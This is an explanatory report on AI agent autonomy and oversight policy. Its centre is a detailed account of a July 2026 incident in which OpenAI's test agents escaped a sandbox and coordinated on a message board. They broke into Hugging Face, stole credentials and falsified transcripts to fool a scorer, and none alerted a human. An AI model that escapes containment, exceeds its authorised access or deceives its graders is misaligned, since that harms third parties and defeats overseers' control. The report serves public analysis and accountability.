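# Should AI systems' capacity to act on their own change what policymakers oversee first?

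## What acting autonomously means, and what the dispute is about

An AI agent is an AI model joined to software that lets it carry out many steps with tools, such as browsing the web or running code, towards a goal that somebody gave it. A model alone only turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as text. The software passes that output to a browser, a command line or a payment service, feeds the result back into the model, and repeats this until the task ends.

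In 2026 some AI agents took actions their developers had not authorised, and reached the systems of real companies and a government portal. In the best-known case, in July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Some researchers, lawmakers and company heads say these incidents crossed a threshold and that governments should move AI oversight up their agenda. Others reply that the incidents did limited harm, that human decisions caused them, or that a hurried response would do more harm than it prevents. Some of the disagreement is about facts, but a fair amount comes from loose use of the words "autonomous", "priority" and "contained".

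### Ability, permission and aims

An autonomous action is a step that an agent takes without a person choosing or approving it. The agent need not have a motive of its own or be disobeying anyone. For example, if someone tells an agent to clear an inbox and it files forty messages while they are away, it has taken forty autonomous actions.

AI "acting on its own" can refer to what a system can do, what it may do without asking, or whether it has aims of its own, and these are easily confused. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) separates ability from permission. It defines autonomy as how far an agent is designed to work without its user's involvement, and treats this as the developer's choice. A very capable agent that must ask before every step therefore has little autonomy, while an agent that has only a calculator but does sums unwatched in the background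 all day has a lot. Businesses make the same distinction in practice. When a new model set a record on a test of ability in May 2026, the newsletter Faster, Please! argued in *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* that the result alone would not persuade American companies to give agents control.

Feng and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that some people deny artificial agents can form true intentions, and they use "intention" to mean whatever prompts an action. That definition is probably good enough for most of the policy dispute. An agent that breaks into a stranger's server does the same damage whether it was pursuing a purpose of its own or taking a shortcut to its assigned goal. The difference would matter for the remedy, however. Tighter limits and clearer instructions should help with an agent that takes a bad route to its assigned goal, but an agent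 with hidden aims might work around both.

### A scale of autonomy, applied to the household bills

Feng and colleagues sort agents into five levels by the role left to the user. They illustrate the levels with a request for a research report, and paying a household's monthly bills shows the same differences.

| Level | The user's role | How the bills get paid |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user opens each bill and makes each payment. The agent looks up an amount or fills in a form on request. |
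| 2 | Collaborator | User and agent split the work under a shared plan, and the user can take over any payment halfway. |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and does the work, but asks which account to use and which bill can wait. The user can pause it and send comments. |
| 4 | Approver | The agent comes to the user only when it is stuck, needs a password, or reaches a step the user marked beforehand, say any payment above $200. |
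| 5 | Observer | The agent pays everything. The user can read the log or press an emergency off-switch. |

UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts*, relaying TechCrunch, reports that agents tested on everyday chores in ShellBench recommended duplicate or wrong bill payments in 40.3% of cases on one task. At level 2 the user has a decent chance of noticing a bad payment, but at level 5 the money has already gone. At level 4 the user can stop the payment only if it is one they marked for approval and they read the request before clicking "approve". Feng and colleagues worry that users will approve requests without reading them, and they concede that a level 4 agent that needs only a simple approval to proceed can be about as risky as a level 5 agent.

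Other scales define their levels differently. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions, compares this scale with the earlier one by Morris and colleagues, which names the AI's role instead of the user's. "Consultant" therefore means the AI at level 2 of the Morris scale but the user at level 3 of this one, a difference that matters to anyone drafting a statute. The compendium also repeats a 2025 statement that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation. That may be true of products with no means of intervention, but it does not fit testing well, since evaluators routinely let an agent work through many steps in a task environment until it finishes or reaches a limit.

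A scale of this kind also doesn't account for agents that escape from testing, because its levels describe how an agent is designed to operate. Feng and colleagues allow that level 5 may be justifiable in a closed environment that keeps the consequences away from the outside world. Builders of such a test environment, or sandbox, intend to keep it cut off from outside systems. If an agent gets out, it is acting at a level of autonomy that nobody chose for it outside the sandbox. The incidents of 2026 largely involved agents departing from their intended design.

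### What METR's time horizon measures

The figure that people most often cite for the growth of agents' abilities comes from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models. Kwa and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the 50% time horizon: the length of task, in the time a human expert needs, that a model completes half the time. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the group pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and for most tasks it takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the task's length. It then runs an agent six times on each task and fits a logistic curve. With *t* for the human time, the estimated chance of success is

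$$p(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(a-b\log t)}}$$

where the agent's own record of successes and failures fixes *a* and *b*. The 50% horizon is the *t* at which *a* equals *b* log *t*. An 80% horizon comes from the same curve at a higher bar, and is always shorter.

In the table METR (2026) published in January, GPT-4, from March 2023, had a time horizon of 3.5 minutes. GPT-5, from August 2025, had a horizon of 214 minutes, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had one of 320 minutes. Claude Opus 4.6 followed in February 2026 at about 12 hours, and in May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. The horizon doubled every 196 days since 2019, and every 89 days since 2024.

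METR's chart warns that measurements above 16 hours are "unreliable with our current task suite", because the suite has too few hard tasks left. Of its 228 tasks, 31 would take a person eight hours or longer, and METR had timed people on only five of those. Estimates below 16 hours can be unreliable too. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 hours to 66. The figure for Mythos Preview reflects the limits of the task suite at least as much as the model's ability.

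METR has since updated its measurements with new evaluations of public models, presented in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models kept improving on tasks where a computer can check the answer, but did worse where success takes judgment. For example, AI models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful. A higher figure, 30 to 40 hours for the best available models, also circulated that month, but it is an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd of the organisation 80,000 Hours from Anthropic's internal capability index, not a METR measurement.

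METR's time horizon is a weaker guide to autonomy than its reputation suggests. METR itself answers "No" to the question of whether it is the length of time that agents can act autonomously. The horizon measures how hard a task an agent can do, which is a matter of ability, not of permission or aims. Even as a measure of ability it sets a low bar, a 50% success rate, which Marcus argues in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* does not address reliability at all. The numbers partly support him. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, quoting METR's data file, gives Opus 4.6 a horizon of 12 hours at 50% success but only about 70 minutes at 80%. The statistician William Fithian (2026) recomputed the horizons in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found the jump from 3 minutes to 30 much easier than the jump from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

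The figures are lower again for real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents inside the company completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours on their own in October, up from 23% in March. The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates from company data that AI reaches 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The upward trend still holds. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans changed the doubling time by less than 10%, although a systematic error in those times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

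An agent that succeeds only half the time could still enter someone's server by mistake, because one success in two attempts is enough. Sceptics tend to treat this unreliability as reassuring, but while it gives customers a reason to wait before buying, it is much less reassuring to the server's owner.

### What it would mean to change priorities

The claim that policymakers should change their priorities can mean at least four things. It can mean that they should give autonomy more attention, through hearings, specialist staff, or a duty on companies to report what their agents do. It can mean that they should address autonomy earlier, which is a stronger demand because legislative time is short and something else has to move down the agenda. It can also mean that autonomy should bring a legal rule into force, as computing power or company revenue might, or that the rules should be stricter.

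These are separate issues. A legislator can want more reporting on agents and oppose any new restriction on them. A law can use autonomy to determine which systems it covers and require only registration. It can also tighten the rules for every large model without mentioning autonomy. People agree more about what deserves policymakers' attention than the tone of the debate suggests. OpenAI says the law should require AI laboratories to publish indicators of how far AI is speeding up their own research, and Naam, who thinks the alarming forecasts are badly wrong, calls transparency the most basic safety policy in AI.

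The proposals for a legal trigger are the most developed. Feng and colleagues suggest "autonomy certificates", in which an outside body states the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may run with given tools in a given environment. The developer must renew the certificate if the agent, its tools or its environment changes. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts their five levels, ties heavier controls to higher ones, and cites the levels of driving automation as a precedent for regulation. Measurement is a weak spot, because the test that Feng and colleagues sketch counts an agent as level 5 if it succeeds without help. This measures what the agent is able to do, which they themselves distinguish from what it is permitted to do, and a regulator would want to know what it is permitted to do in ordinary use.

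### The threshold claim and the objections to it

The threshold claim is that autonomous action with effects in the real world is a change of kind, and that it should move the oversight of AI up the agenda. It rests on four premises:

1. The change is one of kind. A chatbot's error reaches the world through a person who reads it and acts on it, while an agent's error can reach the world directly.
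2. The change has shown itself in the real world, outside laboratory demonstrations.
3. Existing oversight assumes that a person approves each act.
4. Waiting makes correction harder.

Whether premise 1 holds depends partly on which evidence one considers. A five-step scale shows no obvious point where autonomy jumps sharply, and plenty of older software acts without asking anyone. Premise 2 depends on the record of 2026 and on whether that year's incidents were warning shots, meaning incidents with limited harm that people take as evidence of worse to come. Anyone can check premise 3 against the laws and company practice, and the rubber-stamping problem suggests that it may fail unnoticed even where a person clicks "approve".

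Premise 4 relies most on forecasts. Luisa Rodriguez argues in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that if AI helps to build the next AI, each model arrives sooner, leaving less time to check that it is safe before it starts work on its successor. She draws on a METR investigation which estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed about 80% of the speed-up to the company's own AI. Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that higher spending and other inputs explain much of the acceleration. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, on a "reasonable chance" of mass death or an overthrown government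 within six months. It notes that this is an outlier even among people who fear such outcomes, most of whom think in terms of years. Premise 4 therefore has some evidence behind it, much of which outsiders cannot inspect.

Premises 2 and 3, without the other two, would be enough to justify more attention. Justifying stricter rules also requires something like premise 4 and a reason to think that the particular rule would work.

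The charge of over-reaction concerns that last requirement. An over-reaction is a policy response whose costs exceed the harm it can be expected to prevent. A critic can accept every premise and still object to a given bill on this ground. But the critic needs to estimate both the bill's costs and the harm it would prevent, and a list of compliance costs helps only with the first.

A different objection is that autonomy is the wrong variable. On this view, the danger comes from what an agent can access and how capable it is, or from the people who gave it that access and failed to secure it. The calculator agent, which is highly autonomous but harmless, supports this objection, as does the level 4 agent that a single click makes as risky as a level 5 agent. Both examples are evidence against using autonomy as the only trigger for oversight, but they are much weaker evidence against a rule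 that considers autonomy together with tools and environment, as the proposed certificates do.

The remaining objection is that the incidents were contained. This can mean that the system never left its assigned environment, that somebody stopped it after it left, or that it did little harm. Only the first is containment in the strict sense, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face had left their environment. Each claim also needs different evidence. Connection logs help establish whether a system got out, the time between exit and shutdown helps establish whether anyone stopped it, and the victim's own account helps establish the damage. Suppose an agent under test finds an unguarded connection, copies a file from a stranger's server, and halts an hour later because an engineer notices. Containment failed, the response worked, and the harm was small. If no engineer had noticed and the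 agent had halted because its time limit ran out, the harm would have been the same, but safeguards would have played no part in limiting it.

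## The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, July 2026

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, several hundred AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the production systems of Hugging Face and copied private code and data. No person had chosen or approved the target. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July and later published a forensic timeline. On 26 August, OpenAI released a technical report, and Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published an outside account, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. The accounts agree on most of the events but differ on what the agents were trying to achieve.

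### The task and the missing safeguards

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 hacking tasks. Each task gives an agent a target program and a named weakness in it. The agent has to use that weakness to retrieve a "flag", arbitrary data that proves it got in. Retrieving the flag any other way counted as a failure under the instructions.

Many of the tasks appear to be impossible. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of them, or 22%, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed with one another. ExploitGym's creators put the impossible share higher, at 30 to 40%. They had not meant to include impossible tasks, but it is often hard to tell in advance whether a weakness can be exploited.

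OpenAI wanted to know the most its models could do, so it ran them without several protections its products have. In the products, programs called classifiers block dangerous hacking requests, standing instructions tell the agent to stay within bounds, and a second model can review risky steps before they run. Without these, OpenAI relied on the sandbox and its network controls. It had not sealed the sandbox completely, because some work needs software packages from outside. Agents fetched those packages through a shared internal service, which they also used to make contact with each other and to get out of the sandbox.

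Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells. The research model was similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI had trained it to persist at long tasks and to work with other agents. Training had also reinforced some bad behavior. OpenAI later reviewed the records and found cases in which agents were rewarded for copying a hidden reference answer or for breaking into off-limits parts of the system. Agents probed off-limits parts of the system more often as training went on.

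### From the first signs to the last shutdown

The table follows OpenAI's chronology, with Hugging Face's actions added.

| Date (2026) | What the agents did | What people noticed or did |
|---|---|---|
| 20 April | An agent wrote the first known stray file to the shared package service. | |
| 26 May | Agents reached the internet without permission and wrote files to Hugging Face, using credentials that its users had left exposed. | Around this date an OpenAI team noticed agents messaging each other and using the internet against the rules. |
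| 26–27 June | Agents gained administrator rights over the package service. | A monitoring tool raised an alert. On-call staff advised that the run need not stop. |
| 4–5 July | The volume of agent activity brought the service down. | A second alert led responders to an unauthorised account, and OpenAI took the service offline. |
| 6–7 July | | OpenAI brought up a rebuilt service and restarted its hacking evaluations. |
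| 8 July | Agents reached the internet again and set up a new message board. | |
| 11 July | Agents entered Hugging Face's production systems. | |
| 13 July | The attack ended. | Hugging Face cut off the agents' access. |
| 16 July | | Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion without knowing whose agents were responsible. |
| 19 July | Agents in further test runs took over more of OpenAI's own infrastructure. | A third alert led OpenAI to begin stopping the runs. |
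| 20–21 July | | The two companies worked out that they were investigating the same incident, and OpenAI disclosed its role. |
| 25 July | | OpenAI stopped all training and use of the main model. |
| 29 July | | OpenAI found one more version from the same model family and shut it down. |

The trouble began with tasks unrelated to hacking. On 8 May, during training, an agent needed online files to complete a spreadsheet but could not reach them, so it tried unsuccessfully to break out and fetch them. Four days later, another agent was missing a protein database. It guessed that other agents might have the file and left a note: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found such notes and began to answer them.

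After the outage in July, OpenAI's responders repaired the weakness that had given agents administrator rights. They did not treat the messaging as a problem in itself, and OpenAI concedes that its significance was "not apparent" to the leaders responsible for incident response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. The right-hand column of the table is a starting point for anyone who blames human decisions more than the agents.

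OpenAI also estimates that the monitoring it has since installed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The estimate may well be right, but it is the company's own, and the outside investigators did not examine it.

### Four days in July

Sources date the start of the attack differently because they count from different events. Wijk and colleagues start on 7 July, when OpenAI launched the test runs. OpenAI starts its account of the intrusion on 8 July, when agents got back onto the internet. Hugging Face's timeline, which skybrian quotes in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, covers about 17,600 recovered actions from 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 14:14 on 13 July. The agents spent roughly two and a half days of that period inside the company's systems.

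OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another. On the evening of 8 July, one agent that had concluded its task was impossible noticed that others were using the same package service and left a request for help where they would see it. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents had exchanged over a thousand messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had taken part in the attack on Hugging Face.

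OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so the great majority never joined the board. Of 533 agents that had been active on it for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% quickly took part in the attack. This group was skewed, since most of them had already been looking for ways to cheat.

The agents organised themselves more than the investigators had expected. One coordinator sent hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those on the board while it was active. Agents adopted rules for who could veto a risky step, and later began signing messages cryptographically because some had impersonated others. Agents that had nearly used up their computing budget volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their own tasks. But agents also overwrote each other's files, and some confidently forecast system resets that never happened.

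On 10 July, an agent found 14 working user credentials in a public dataset and shared them on the board, which gave the agents a way into Hugging Face. Early the next morning, an agent got one of the company's servers to return private information, and by the afternoon agents were running their own commands on the company's machines. In under 13 hours, they went from running code on one machine to having administrative access across several groups of servers.

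OpenAI gives the fullest list of what the agents reached:

- They ran code on 41 of the production servers that process datasets.
- They downloaded four private code repositories.
- They obtained credentials for databases, cloud accounts, the company's private network and its staff messaging platform.
- They copied private benchmark data, including a 731-megabyte file from a user's account, and put portions of what they took in public repositories.
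- They altered one private code repository and proposed a change to it, which never went into production.

The agents also used systems that belonged to others. They stored data in an account on a service that OpenAI does not name and used a customer's machine at the cloud company Modal as a launchpad. Modal says its own platform was not compromised.

### What the agents were after

Wijk and colleagues argue that the agents went to Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI says the agents were trying to cheat by finding the solutions online, but within hours of setting up the board, they had worked out how to compute the flag for any task, so they already had the answers. They had also read the paper that describes ExploitGym, and inferred from it that the scorer would check the record of their steps and fail any agent that got its flag by another route. Much of the agents'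 work on the board then went into fooling that second check.

OpenAI had never set up the second check, so an agent that submitted its computed flag would have passed. If the investigators are right, hundreds of agents broke into Hugging Face to get around that check.

The evidence for their reading is decent, though it rests on AI classification. The investigators had an AI model review the transcripts of 100 agents that joined the attack at its busiest hour. It tagged 97 of them as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or in records of earlier attempts, and many had both tags. Asked to pick one main motive for each agent, the model chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or earlier attempts for about 30%. The investigators had no time to check these tags closely and warn that the two motives are hard to tell apart. Hugging Face also seems to have grown more cautious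 about motive. Dubach notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that an edit to the company's account replaced stronger language about answer keys with a statement about apparent connections.

Keeping answer keys out of agents' reach would remove one reason to break in, but it would not stop an agent from breaking in to find out how it will be graded.

The transcripts include the reasoning that the agents wrote out before acting, which often shows that they knew they were acting without authorization. This contradicts a July report in Fortune (2026) that the AI "didn't know it was hacking" and may not even have regarded its work as cheating. One agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another acknowledged that the attack was outside the intended scope, then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." One agent did decline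 to take part, and another vetoed a plan to email a dataset's owner because it considered this social engineering. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none did.

In at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, an agent also tampered with the evidence by making the record show something other than the command it had run. All the cases the investigators found were small tests aimed at the automated scorer. The agents rarely reasoned about deceiving people, although some put harmless-looking labels on malicious files they sent to Hugging Face.

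Most of this can be explained without a hidden aim, as an agent taking a bad route to its assigned goal. The volunteers are harder to explain this way, because an agent that wrecks its own chance of success to help others has stopped pursuing its assigned goal, at least as OpenAI meant it. OpenAI's training in teamwork is a plausible explanation, but the investigators were not asked to look into training.

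### What the investigators saw, and what they were not asked

Wijk and colleagues worked at OpenAI's offices for six days, over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. They obtained about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the message board with 1.2 million entries, many of them fragments of files. They estimate that the agents in those transcripts produced well over 95% of the board's activity, but because of gaps in the records they could read only a little over 90% of it.

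On their first two visits, the investigators worked from about 285 selected transcripts, which OpenAI later calculated held only about 30% of the activity aimed at Hugging Face. They did not learn that agents had successfully falsified transcripts until the third visit, when they had a larger set. They would have missed this if the inquiry had ended after two days, as planned.

Three people had six days to review over a thousand very long transcripts, which was more than they could read themselves. They delegated most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. They spot-checked its work and found errors, and they say they cannot rule out that it misled them.

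OpenAI paid the investigators no fee but gave them about $400,000 worth of free computing. It could redact anything not already public, allowed only thirty verbatim excerpts of the models' reasoning, and removed some context about how it had trained and used the main model. The investigators stand by their conclusions, but admit that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in influenced some decisions about drafting and redaction. A commenter on LessWrong's copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* called OpenAI's terms "extremely restrictive" and asked for the kind of access that American transport accident investigators get.

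The larger limitation is the scope the two sides agreed on. It left out whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the security compromise went, and how well the company investigated and responded. It also left out whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and all events after 13 July. The public therefore depends on what the two companies chose to publish about the damage and the response.

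### Whether anyone contained it

The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* credits Hugging Face with "catching and containing" the attack. Containment in the strict sense, keeping the agents off the internet, was OpenAI's job, and OpenAI failed at it more than once. Agents got out in May. OpenAI brought the rebuilt package service online early on 6 July, and agents were back on the internet just after midnight on 8 July. OpenAI's logs record these events.

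Hugging Face cut the agents off on 13 July, having detected and analysed the intrusion "largely with AI of our own", as it wrote in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). But the attack had already lost much of its force. At about 01:30 on 12 July a large share of the agents on the board stopped at the same moment, and by early that day all eleven of the main coordinators that the investigators identified were gone. Wijk and colleagues think some outside process probably killed them but do not know what it was, so as far as anyone has shown, that part of the decline was luck.

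OpenAI was slower to realise what had happened. After Hugging Face disclosed the attack, OpenAI contacted the company as a worried customer to ask whether OpenAI's own data had been affected. On 20 July, it asked for help revoking Hugging Face credentials that OpenAI staff had found. Willison (2026) recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI realised the breaches were one incident when it learned that Hugging Face had already revoked those credentials.

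Meanwhile, OpenAI had continued its hacking evaluations. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found keys that earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain administrator rights. Agents also read 956 secrets, such as passwords and access keys, from OpenAI's own store. An alert came at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the runs at 17:37, more than eight days after agents first entered Hugging Face's production systems.

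The third sense of "contained", that the harm was small, has the most support. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) reports that the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets whose names suggest a link to ExploitGym or a similar benchmark. Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets. OpenAI reports no effect on its own customers' data or on its services. Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to law enforcement, but after OpenAI came forward, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed there was "no malicious intent".

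Still, private source code and a large set of credentials left the company, and OpenAI gives no figure for what the clean-up cost anyone. The harm was also small partly because the agents were looking for clues about a scorer, and Hugging Face had little to offer them. One agent held a key that could have restarted or deleted working servers, but it refrained because it judged the ethical risk too great. That is to its credit, in a sense, but a company's security should not depend on such restraint, because an agent with a destructive task could have used the same access just as easily.

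One of the investigators, speaking personally in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, called the attack "a major warning shot". The term fits in that the attack had a real victim but did limited harm. Whether it is also evidence of worse to come depends on how unusual the conditions were. OpenAI calls it an "outlier scenario" that combined impossible tasks, very persistent models and unplanned messaging, but also tells other companies to treat deliberate attacks by groups of agents as a credible near-term threat.

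### Whether a model under test counts as deployed

A deployed system is one that customers or the developer's own staff use, as opposed to one in training or under test. The agents attacked Hugging Face during evaluation runs, and nobody was relying on the output of those runs for anything else, so the runs were not deployment by this definition.

The models are harder to classify than the runs. GPT-5.6 Sol was on sale at the time, but the copies used in the attack lacked the protections that customers' copies have. The research model was never on sale, but a small number of OpenAI staff used it for internal research, which comes close to counting as use by the developer's own staff. OpenAI also changed its description of the research model. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) quoted the company in July calling it "pre-release", but in August OpenAI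 said it had never intended to release it. Wijk and colleagues tried to establish whether the models were internally deployed or used only for testing. They could confirm that GPT-5.6 Sol was a public product, but for the research model they had to rely on OpenAI's statement, and the redacted context concerned how OpenAI had used it.

Whether a rule for deployed systems applied would therefore depend on whether deployment was judged by the model or by the particular run, even though the break-in at Hugging Face would have been the same in either case.

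OpenAI argues that its products are much safer than the configuration it was testing. In experiments after the incident, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 in some cases when they ran with the products' software and standing instructions. OpenAI also found that its review system would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the runs it checked. These results are preliminary and come from the company itself, but they are plausible and should reassure customers. They are less reassuring for third parties like Hugging Face, because they imply that the most dangerous version of a model may be the one its developer is still testing.

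## Whether the break-in shows autonomous AI or human failure

Nobody seriously disputes that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, or that OpenAI's staff missed chances to stop them. People disagree about whether the agents' abilities or the company's carelessness explains the break-in. If the agents' abilities explain it, governments have reason to worry about every system with similar abilities. Carelessness would instead make OpenAI the natural focus, and other laboratories could avoid the same trouble by being more careful.

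Some commentators call the break-in a warning shot, some call the alarm overblown, and others see a familiar kind of corporate failure. Those who find the alarm overblown often blame the company too.

### The case for a warning shot

Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, says in Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026) that no human was in the loop, nobody intended the attack, and it did real harm. Joshua Saxe, who used to work on AI security at Meta, says in Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* that people in his field have run tests like OpenAI's for years, but the models are now powerful enough for a failed test to spill into real systems.

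In *The Hugging Face Incident*, on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander concedes that the test was about hacking, that OpenAI had turned off some guardrails and may have botched the test environment, and that in some sense the AI only did what it was told. But he argues that dangerous AI was always going to work this way.

Early language models learned to predict text, so in practice they imitated people, and a model that imitates a nice person is fairly safe. But companies want agents that finish jobs, so they also train models by rewarding success at tasks such as coding and hacking. Alexander thinks this training gives a model something like goals: to succeed at the current task, to repeat whatever worked before, and to gain abilities that help it succeed in general. Such a model will sometimes complete a task in ways its makers never wanted.

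OpenAI's findings fit this account fairly well. The company describes an agent in training that had to publish a post with a particular time stamp, on a site that didn't let it set the time. The agent explored its surroundings, discovered that its browser had unrestricted rights over the machine, and used them to change the time. It then received a reward, which can make an agent more likely to explore again.

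Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long criticised the AI industry's claims, is a less obvious member of this camp. In *OpenAI's disconcerting hack of HuggingFace*, he treats the result as something like an upper bound, because OpenAI had disabled guardrails that might have prevented it. He also takes some comfort that the system was cheating on a test and had set itself no larger goal. He still thinks the incident should serve as a warning, because the guardrails on products can fail too and nobody can promise that future models won't do the same.

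Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside investigators, goes much further. Writing for herself in Planned Obsolescence, she said this warning shot "might be the last one we get". She also wrote that, compared with the cheating known from six months earlier, the incident felt more than halfway to a full AI takeover. She offers this as a feeling, and no scale exists to check it. Hobbhahn's claims are much easier to defend, and they hold whether or not a takeover is near.

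### The case that the alarm was overblown

Miranda Bogen, chief technologist at the Center for Democracy & Technology, told Mother Jones in the week of OpenAI's disclosure that the rhetoric was "very overblown". OpenAI had removed the safeguards and was trying to get the system to show that it could carry out cyberattacks. The system did that sort of thing, but by a route OpenAI had not expected. In Scientific American, Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, similarly saw no wholly new method of hacking, though he was struck that the agent could combine several weaknesses and keep going into a live system.

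Both spoke before the technical reports came out, and some of what they said now looks wrong. Bogen described a contained experiment "that was noted and caught". But Hugging Face caught it, and OpenAI did not connect its own agents with the attack until 20 July.

The computer scientist Cal Newport argues that the model came up with a quirky plan, as language models often do, and that OpenAI was sloppy enough to let its software carry it out. The ExploitGym paper had already reported that agents often got in through a weakness other than the one they had been given. Newport concludes that security professionals should prepare for trouble but that other people needn't worry much.

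Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, argues that basic engineering would have prevented the break-in. In PBS's *What Really Happened When OpenAI Bots Escaped a Cybersecurity Test?* (2026), she says OpenAI built agents to attack computers, gave them an impossible task to see what would happen, and ran them in an insecure environment without monitoring.

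Parts of this are overstated. Neither OpenAI nor ExploitGym's creators meant to set impossible tasks. OpenAI also had some monitoring, which raised alerts in June and twice in July. People handled those alerts badly, which is arguably worse for the company than having had none.

Khlaaf is also unimpressed by the agents' apparent solidarity, which frightened many readers of the transcripts. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) describes how agents that had seen forbidden answers were considered "poisoned" and recruited for sacrificial experiments. Another agent argued that sacrificing one agent could "save hundreds". Khlaaf answers that OpenAI trains its agents to collaborate, and that their language resembles that of hackers' message boards from the early 2000s, which may have been in the training data.

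OpenAI's findings support the point about collaboration. It found that agents had sometimes improvised channels to each other during training, that training had reinforced the habit, and that the more serious exchanges became sharply more common over one training run. Her point about hackers' boards is a guess, and she says a real investigation would have to find out what the data was. The explanation is also not very reassuring, because OpenAI learned only after the break-in that it had been teaching this habit.

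Khlaaf rejects Cotra's conclusion partly because the investigators saw the agents' messages and written reasoning but not the system logs. This is a fair objection to claims about motive, because an agent's written reasoning may not reflect what caused its action. The objection is weaker against claims about what the agents did, since OpenAI and Hugging Face each reconstructed much of the agents' activity from their own records.

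### The case against the company

Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues at Princeton (2026) turn the complaint about carelessness into a method for investigators. Their paper, *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, proposes the term "AI model hazards" for conventional failures of operational and technical safeguards for which a company can be held to account. An investigator who thinks in these terms asks mainly who set the goals, who loosened which rules, who saw each alert, and who decided to carry on, rather than why the model behaved as it did.

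Their main evidence is a series of lapses over 64 days, from the first sighting of agents on the internet in May to the shutdown of the last version of the model on 29 July. Most of this account matches OpenAI's own chronology. But they overstate the scale of the June warning by attaching to it the figures of 1,200 agents and 70,000 messages, which Wijk and colleagues give for 7 to 13 July.

Nguyen and colleagues also write that there is no evidence that the agents could not be controlled. That is true if "controlled" means stopped. *On the Loose* (2026), from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, points out that the agents never copied themselves out of OpenAI's infrastructure. The model kept running on the company's own computers, so OpenAI could switch it off once it knew what to switch off. Containing the agents was harder. OpenAI tried to restore containment on 5 and 6 July,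 but containment failed again within two days.

In *Detecting AI Agent Failures Is Not Enough to Govern Them*, Singh (2026) describes the relation between agent and company more usefully. He and Samir Passi use "delegated discretion" to mean an agent's freedom to choose how it pursues an assignment. The agents did choose to go to Hugging Face, and Singh can accept this. But OpenAI gave them the freedom to choose, so it remained responsible for keeping them within limits, even when it could not foresee their specific actions.

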